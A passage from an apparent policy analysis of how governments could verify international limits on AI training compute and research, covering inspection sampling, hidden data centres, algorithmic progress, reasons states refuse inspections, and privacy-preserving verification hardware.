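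If a country had 100,000 H100s and the limit were MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP, 32 of those chips could do that much training in a year. This follows Shavit in assuming that chips run at their full rated speed, which helps the cheat. The share of chips involved, q, is then about 0.0003, and inspectors would need to check roughly 7,600 chips. This figure applies to runs that continue to at least twice the limit, because snapshots from before a run passes the limit can't prove a violation. A cheat could use fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then have more chances to check each one, and Shavit finds that the cheat gains very little.

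If the limit were ten times higher, inspectors would need to check only about a tenth as many chips. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could enforce a limit of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP across ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. On the same assumptions, MIRI's limit, which is about a tenth as high, would require about 2,300 inspectors, and the number would grow with the world's stock of chips.

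MIRI's draft would put inspectors permanently in the declared sites, so it would not rely on random checks of this kind at first. This is sensible while few chips can keep trustworthy logs. Random checks would become more attractive if on-chip mechanisms improved, because governments could then let fewer foreigners into their data centres.

### What works now

Governments could start with whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new hardware. A large AI project involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Baker and colleagues point out that these witnesses could also reveal attempts to defeat the technical checks, such as altering a chip design. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, which would be easier if AI did more of the research.

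| Method | Ready now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Yes | Takes many inspectors, with access to sensitive buildings |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes | Nobody knows how reliably they would expose a secret state project |
| Power readings and satellite pictures | Yes, for finding large sites | They do not show what the chips are calculating |
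| Chip registry | Nearly | Governments must agree to share records and open their factories |
| Location checks by signal delay | Nearly | Someone could steal a chip's secret key |
| Network taps and compute accounting | No | Engineers must develop the devices and the methods of analysis |
| Re-running part of a training run | No | False records might pass |
| On-chip FLOP counting | No | There is no working prototype that could resist a hostile government |

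Verification experts have thought for some time that ordinary inspections are feasible. Ansari reports that Akash Wasil and colleagues concluded in 2024 that visits to data centres and chip factories needed some further research but no fundamentally new technology. Later designs focus on how inspectors, once inside, could learn what the chips are doing.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and use a jointly checked data centre to analyse confidential records. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could spread training over small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve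 quickly, and that the rules would cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies. Verification would be easier if any of these assumptions is too pessimistic.

Scher and Thiergart also say that most methods need years of development, but they think governments could probably verify many agreements even if the agreements were needed very soon. They think giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. If there is no technical way to verify what a chip is being used for, an inspector can monitor it in person, and if that is not enough, the owner can turn it off.

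The two reports therefore disagree less than they seem to. Inspectors could verify today that a known group of chips is switched off, and could probably verify soon that its connections are too slow for large-scale training. They could not yet verify that a company's confidential training run followed a detailed set of safety rules. A strict halt is easier to check than a set of safety rules, though politically much harder to agree on.

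A slower start could also make the technology less useful. Ansari argues that governments can require new features in chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and suggests that this concentration could end sometime between 2032 and 2036. If developers began serious work on the missing mechanisms at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would reach widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 on Ansari's timetable.

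When Baker and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no attention. Funders had granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, and expected to spend another $2–10 million on hardware mechanisms after a 2025 announcement. Ordinary computer security offers limited help, because it usually assumes the customer can trust the chipmaker or the cloud company. An inspector checking on a government must allow that both may be helping it cheat.

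## What could verification miss?

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in July 2026 that inspectors are most likely to miss a data centre that nobody has told them about. They had sorted the checks in eight earlier proposals by purpose. Some checks keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, some make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and some find chips that are already outside the system. The proposals concentrate on the monitored chips.

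Koopmanschap and Barten then asked how each verification task changes when a forbidden project needs fewer chips. Inspectors could still monitor known chips, because they check each one on site and could have the building's power cut as a last resort. New chips also stay manageable, because governments could halt production if tracking broke down, and a secret chip factory would be bigger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied. There is no similar fallback for hidden data centres, because nobody can cut the power to a building they have not found.

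### How small a site could inspectors find?

Data centres are identifiable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs far more cooling than an ordinary building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

The table shows these detection limits and how long each site would take to reach the lowest and highest training limits in the proposals, at the H100 speed used earlier.

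| H100-equivalents | Could others find it if nobody tried to hide it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Much less reliably | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | Hardly, from outside | 9½ months | 790 years |

A site small enough to escape notice is unlikely to exceed Aguirre's limit but could easily exceed MIRI's. MIRI set its limit well below the level it considers dangerous, so one such breach would not be a catastrophe.

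Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say researchers have barely studied concealment by governments.

The figure of 10,000 for sites in plain view is based on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish the size at which detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do much better with other sources. But Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical obstacles, not legal or commercial ones, and did not address how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

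Power records have a similar limit. Researchers estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to examine individually. They estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres exceed 0.1 megawatts, roughly 100 H100-equivalents, but millions of other businesses also use electricity on that scale.

### Counting what is missing

Investigators could also work backwards from the number of chips sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of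 the largest hidden cluster.

The ceiling is high, since a million H100s working together could pass even Aguirre's limit in a month. It may also be too low, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* models ownership from sales figures and company reports, and its estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips. Ownership data also doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. It also warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If a government quietly took over chips from one of its own companies, they would still count among the 15.7 million, so the ceiling is a better guide to what smugglers could hide than to what a state could hide.

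If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. No new chips would reach the hidden sites, and the chips already there would gradually wear out. But each surviving chip could become more useful as training methods improved.

### Better algorithms shrink the target

Scher and colleagues use the earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Satellites would detect most projects with 10,000 chips, but they would probably miss one with 370.

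That estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach that level and measures how fast this minimum fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

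The table below applies each rate to a project that needs 10,000 chips today. The last column shows when the project would fit within 16 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after three years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of both newer ranges) | 1,250 | 9 years |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 370 | 6 years |
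| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 10 | Under 3 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI's newer forecast) | 1 or 2 | Just over 2 years |

All these rates are uncertain because companies often keep their training compute secret, so analysts fit trends to a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Extended over twelve months, that would be an implausible 240-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

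A small secret project might also gain less from better algorithms than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the progress that analysts credited to better algorithms may therefore have come from companies training larger models each year, which a cap would prevent. But the paper's largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it extrapolates their results to runs 100,000 times larger.

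Some of the measured progress also comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. A secret project could use distillation to reproduce what existing models can do, but distillation alone would not take it beyond them. This limit would help an agreement signed before anyone had built a dangerous model, but would help much less if the agreement came afterwards.

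A cap on compute would not stop progress entirely. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Improvements can also arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at their rate of threefold a year. Inspectors could prepare for steady improvements by lowering the limits each year, but they might learn of a sudden one only after somebody had used it.

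### Limiting research as well as chips

Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts research in order to slow this decline. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and advances in designing or making AI chips. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, stays legal if it does not make AI more capable in general. A division of the inspectorate decides which restricted projects may continue under supervision and which must stop. Members may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

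Under Article IX, each country sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. It also gives people a secure way to report a forbidden discovery they make by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and put auditors inside risky organisations.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance the most capable AI. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The wider pool includes about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and millions with at least basic technical knowledge.

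The draft borrows from nuclear policy. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. From 1994, an international centre helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. But a nuclear scientist who defied those controls still needed uranium or plutonium to make a bomb, whereas an AI researcher can test many ideas with a few chips.

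*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help with verification. They fall into four groups, each with an obvious gap.

| Target | Examples | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants | A small team that keeps quiet |
| Declared organisations | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Work done somewhere else |
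| Declared chips | Review of training code, screening of what people ask AI models to do | Anything on undeclared chips |
| Spread of models and methods | Better security at AI companies | Whatever has already leaked |

Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence to be the most useful means of detecting secret projects. An agreement could copy the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. At declared organisations, software could scan code and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious, which would expose fewer trade secrets.

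Scher also sees a way to make secret discoveries less useful. A hidden team might test a new training method on its own few chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. If every large cluster were monitored, the team would have to submit its code, and inspectors could compare its method with known ones. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This would not work if the team's hidden site was large enough for the final training run.

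The experiments would be hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's draft does not require anyone to declare a cluster that small. But the most important advances may be easier to notice. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* describes a review that found the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

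A ban would also discourage many people who might otherwise continue openly. Scher guesses total effort on this research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The remaining researchers might be those with government backing.

### When AI does the research

Monitoring a few thousand experts makes sense only while AI progress depends on them. Scher expects that AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A hidden project would then need chips but few human experts, so inspectors would have fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research limits too.

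Governments could require companies to block such research on the models they run, but that rule would not cover a stolen or published model running on someone else's chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

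Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Training produces many copies, because developers spread the model over thousands of chips and save it repeatedly. A government could destroy every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to convince its rivals that it had. Barnett therefore wants limits in place before anyone trains a model that could do AI research by itself.

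### Scientific freedom and surveillance

Checking compliance with limits on research could be very intrusive. Scher's list of measures includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, undercover operations and lie detectors, which the scientific community does not accept as a reliable way to screen people. Scher admits that governments could misuse such measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Scher also says that some may prove undesirable on closer study.

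Even a well-meaning regulator would struggle to draw the boundary. A method invented to help a model read medical scans might also improve AI generally, and nobody can reliably predict this. A cautious regulator would block some harmless work, and researchers might avoid topics near the boundary.

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but argue that the alternatives are worse. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and governments could control those models only by monitoring everybody. They doubt this would work and consider it morally undesirable. This argument is their best answer on privacy, because closely supervising some tens of thousands of specialists would affect far fewer people than surveillance of the whole population.

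Scher and colleagues also argue that an unrestricted race poses a greater threat of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear publications, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control to prevent abuse.

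This argument depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect. Someone who thinks it is far off would see the trade as giving up scientific freedom now for protection against a remote danger. The safeguards would be weakest in authoritarian countries, where researchers might be unable to challenge an order in court. The draft suggests letting researchers' own governments supervise the interviews, which would protect them from foreign abuse but not from abuse by their own government.

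An agreement could leave research unrestricted and tighten its compute limits instead. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, or in two years at the tenfold rate. MIRI's draft does not monitor runs smaller than 10²² FLOP, so inspectors would soon have to supervise much smaller projects.

### A reason to hurry or a reason to doubt?

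Barnett treats these limits as a reason to act soon. Most leading AI chips are still in relatively few large data centres, but smaller countries are quickly acquiring more. Governments can build a registry later, but they cannot easily recover chips that have scattered, and they can hardly reverse the spread of a better algorithm. Barnett also expects no clear warning before the last chance to impose limits has passed. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can predict what a new model will be able to do.

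Barnett asks governments to take measures that would keep a later halt to AI development possible, rather than to stop it now. The immediate steps are to find existing chips, build location checks into new ones, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres. Governments would also restrict the spread of chipmaking equipment and pay for research on monitoring. All this would cost fairly little, and most of it would be useful even if governments eventually chose milder rules.

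An advocate of dialogue can accept every number here and still conclude that strict treaties will not last. Starting early would make the first search easier but would not stop the required compute from falling. Barnett says governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months, and those are the hardest rules to verify. A treaty might then bind the governments that allow inspections while others kept developing AI in buildings nobody had found. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that control would need ever more intrusive surveillance as the technology got cheaper, which is consistent with MIRI's own account of what happens if algorithms keep improving.

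This objection is stronger against a treaty meant to last decades than against one meant to last a few years. A short halt could still give researchers time to work on safety, even if secret projects slowly caught up. The objection is also weak against high limits such as Aguirre's, at least for now, because a violator would need a very large site to break them within a year. But at the tenfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁴ in three years, and 1,000 chips could train it in a month.

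## Why might a state that means to comply still refuse inspections?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Mark Daley points out in the defence magazine War on the Rocks (August 2026) that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Soviet leaders had long called inspection a cover for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, and they went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

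A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a violation. It may also be keeping the agreement and hiding something else.

### Too little access or too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals most often fail to agree on arms control because inspectors would learn more than whether a state was complying, and the other side could use the extra information in a war or an arms race. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, the paper argues, because an honest state could dispel that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

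In their model one state might arm in secret, and the other can inspect it, attack it or arm in response. An agreement has to meet two conditions. The chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter cheating, and access must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If τ is the chance of detection, the agreement works only when

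τ(min) ≤ τ ≤ τ(max).

Inspections must reveal enough to show whether a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. If any inspection thorough enough to show compliance would also reveal too much, no agreement is possible, even with a state that means to comply.

As an invented example, suppose satellites alone have a 30% chance of detecting cheating, and deterring it takes a 70% chance. The inspecting state values the agreement at 5 units more than an attack launched without information from inspections. If every ten points of detection gained through inspections makes an attack 1 unit more attractive, the state still prefers the agreement by 1 unit at 70%. If every ten points adds 2 units, attacking becomes the better choice once detection passes 55%, short of the 70% needed for deterrence, so no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides.

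In the model, some agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would be no better off than without an agreement, whereas keeping it would save both sides the cost of the race. This assumes that a state can do little arming before the other side notices, which is doubtful for a training run that takes three days.

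Britain had an innocent reason to refuse inspections between the world wars. France wanted inspections to verify any limits on armies and air forces. Britain resisted, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and inspectors would have found out. France was relying on a British promise of help against Germany, and learning of the shortage would have given it reason to doubt that promise. The powers did manage to limit large warships, because spies could count them in the shipyards without inspections.

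Iraq's refusal had worse consequences. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded Saddam. He had reason to fear the inspectors, since the CIA had penetrated earlier teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would have been avoided without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting the regime. That is a bold claim about a war with several causes. Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so it was not acting entirely in good faith.

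American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of guilt. The strength of such evidence depends on how often innocent governments also refuse inspections. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government is cheating, and that a cheating government would refuse 90% of the time. If an honest government would refuse 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 69%. If an honest government would refuse 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 27%. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as nuclear agreements do. That would be fair only if inspectors limited their requests to access that an honest state could give without serious harm to itself.

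The 1987 INF Treaty shows that careful inspection design can help. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In the second round, it asked for access to one production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how the permitted ones worked. Inspectors also used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026).

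The Soviet side had changed too, as its political leaders concluded that the military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues more generally that upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can lead a state that expects deception to risk intensive verification.

### Which technologies are easy to inspect?

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, but more access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread.

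| | Few other uses | Used throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements that relied on intelligence or tightly restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

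States can let nuclear inspectors examine a fuel plant closely because the plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Inspecting a satellite before launch, however, could reveal a great deal about a modern army. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used in both the military and the civilian economy, and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The only agreement they found in this category was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

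They expect AI to land in the dead zone too, and recommend that states limit what others do with AI rather than what they possess. But this forecast goes beyond their evidence. They left components and supporting technologies such as microprocessors out of the 24, partly because states gain little from limiting them, and they describe AI itself as an enabling technology. They are also mainly concerned with telling military AI from civilian AI. A cap on training doesn't require that distinction, and MIRI's limit, for example, applies to a hospital's model as much as to an army's.

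Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could have verified the ban easily, but the economic cost might have been too high. A cap on all large training runs likewise gives up some useful civilian AI so that inspectors have fewer questions to ask.

### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

Daley places the data centres used for advanced AI between missile silos and biology laboratories. Like silos, they are large and hard to hide, but the same cluster may serve customers, train new models, analyse intelligence and run military programmes. The table, which builds on Daley's examples, lists what else an inspector might learn.

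| What inspectors examine | Why they need it | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | To work out how much training is possible | How fast the country could turn its computing power to a war effort |
| Connections between chips | To see whether they could train one large model | Bottlenecks, and where sabotage would do most harm |
| Records of use and breakdowns | To look for undeclared work | The rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and how reliable its equipment is |
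| Code, data and saved models | To check a declared run | Methods worth copying, or the model itself |
| The building and its staff | To rule out hidden equipment | Which rooms do secret work, and whom a spy might recruit |

A state that means to comply may still refuse inspections because they could help a rival plan an attack on its data centres. Satellites already show where the largest ones are, but inspectors would also see their cooling systems and power supplies. Those details are particularly sensitive under an agreement like MIRI's.

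### Separating the evidence from the secrets

Daley tests these worries on a more modest agreement than MIRI's. The United States and China could both continue training AI models, but each would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare limited extracts from these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match.

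Inspections appeal to governments because each gets warning of what the other is building. A government that expects a small lead to become permanent would not want to give that warning, and Daley assumes, without showing, that neither the United States nor China expects this. The two countries have agreed to much less. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September have no verification or enforcement. Coe and Vaynman would predict such an agreement between two wary rivals, since neither measure lets inspectors into a building.

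For anything more, Daley requires "filterability". Monitoring equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and passed on, because a promise to ignore secrets is not enough. This extends the idea of demonstrable control in Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). A host can decide where a human inspector goes and confiscate the notes afterwards, but cannot stop the inspector from turning to look at something or prove what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution is easier to trust. But the inspecting side may have to explain how its equipment works, which could reveal its own secrets, so old and well-understood devices have an advantage.

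Better AI makes it harder to design a filter that lets inspectors see violations without exposing other secrets. AI can help inspectors spot a forbidden training run in power readings and satellite pictures. But it can also combine harmless-looking compliance reports with job advertisements, publications and chip shipments to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected country also has to consider what future systems might learn from the data it hands over today. Vaynman had already warned that a government would no longer know which details it needed to hide.

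Less frequent reports would reveal less about a laboratory's schedule, but a training run can pass MIRI's limit within days, so a quarterly report would come far too late. Daley also expects domestic opponents of an agreement to use any doubt the filter leaves to demand more access, which would bring back the original problem.

### What engineers can offer

The simplest reply is to let the equipment report only "yes" or "no", as the INF sensor did. Researchers have worked on similar tools that would confirm a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design.

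For AI, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It resembles Shavit's re-runs, except that a sealed part of a processor recalculates the sampled work and the customer learns only whether the results matched. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), secure hardware rechecks randomly chosen steps while a model trains, stops the run if the error is too large, and issues a certificate at the end.

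Both methods are forms of Confidential Computing and, like it, are vulnerable to an owner who attacks the chip. Industry has made more progress with running models this way than with training them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring Confidential Computing into everyday use for answering customers. It also says that the gap between demonstrations and production systems is substantial and that current efforts mostly leave out training.

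Another approach avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It works as follows:

1. The gateway computes a hash of everything that goes in or out. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
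2. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of every signal sent to the inspector, so the owner can see that nothing else is leaking.
3. The gateway rewrites spare fields in each message and adjusts its timing, because the owner could hide information in either. Both sides jointly generate the random numbers this requires.
4. The inspector later picks some hashes, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a sealed facility that checks it without showing it to the inspector.

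If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. But the gateway is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration model. The gateway would stop the results of a secret training run from leaving through those cables, but it would not stop the run itself. Someone would also have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a portable drive.

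Cryptographers offer a third reply, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove that a training run followed the rules while keeping the model and data private. Baker and colleagues found that in early 2025 such proofs still required a great deal of computation for AI and did not hide the model's architecture. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day examine the secret information and report only its conclusion, if the technology develops favourably.

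Engineers have demonstrated limited ways to check compliance without exposing secrets for missiles and some smaller AI jobs, but nobody has shown that these methods work for a leading training run controlled by a hostile government. No filter can protect a secret that inspectors must learn to confirm compliance, such as the number of chips an army owns.

Joint trials would at least show both governments what the equipment can do. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan to compare methods. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws on that history but says the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, a German commentary in IPG-Journal, agrees and proposes that countries open only their riskiest models to testing, much as New START opened only part of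 each arsenal. That would protect many secrets, but it would not reveal a risky model that a country had failed to declare.

### Company secrets

A state might refuse inspections to protect its companies' trade secrets, because much of what an inspector could see belongs to companies. During the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections for the same reason. An AI company's methods may be even easier to steal, because a competitor can use a good idea without building a new factory.

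Such a leak could matter to governments too. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer six months ahead needs about a third as much compute as its rival. A rival that learned those methods would gain as much as if it had tripled its chips. It could also fit a secret project into a smaller building, so careless inspections that leaked the methods could make later violations harder to find.

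MIRI's draft requires the inspectorate to take every precaution with commercial secrets, and its staff would face criminal penalties for leaks. Because the American and Chinese governments would see everything the inspectorate learns, these rules would protect OpenAI's methods from a journalist or a smaller country but not from the Chinese government. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an independent monitor could avoid exposing secrets by reporting only whether each side was complying, provided both sides trusted it to be impartial and to keep out spies. MIRI's draft instead gives both governments full access so that neither has to rely on the inspectorate's judgement.

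Governments have sometimes accepted the commercial risk of inspections. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the inspectors in. But those inspectors mostly had to account for uranium and plutonium, whereas an inspector who re-runs part of an AI training run needs the code and data that a competitor would most like to have.

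## What do those between the two sides propose?

Several proposals try to avoid both a treaty that the United States and China will not sign and talks that bind nobody. They differ mainly in what governments would do first: develop ways to check compliance, agree on limits that apply only if AI proves dangerous, start with openness and add duties later, or pass national laws and use trade to spread them. Governments could combine these approaches, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the best-known plan of 2026.

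### Build the tools first

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

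The letter asks governments to prepare for coordination later, a point that Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who would go further, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories' reason is that no company or country can slow AI down alone. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped, since people who disagree about the right limit can still agree that nobody today could check whether a limit was being followed.

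Engineers need something more definite. Amodo, a hardware firm developing verification tools, gives three examples of what a developer might have to prove in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, each suited to a different kind of rule.

| What the developer would prove | Rule it would help to check |
|---|---|
| These chips are only running finished models | A halt or cap on training |
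| The model on these chips, perhaps one doing the company's own AI research, has passed certain tests | A limit that depends on test results |
| Training is following agreed code and data | Detailed safety rules |

Some tools would work for several of these claims and others for only one, so Amodo wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most. The firm is building a pilot system that taps the network and recomputes work to check it, using one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. This work provides a useful kind of evidence that the field has lacked, though a rack is much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

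Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, but they support work on verification. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, includes verification among the measures that would cost little or be useful even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless.

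The main objection is that better tools do not make governments want a rule. The United States began Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, in 1959. In 1974 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting the size of underground tests, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, two years after the joint measurements in Nevada and Kazakhstan. On Ansari's timetable, on-chip mechanisms would not be in wide use before 2032 even if serious work began now. Until then, a government that wanted to avoid limits could say that the tools were not ready.

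### Limits that wait for a trigger

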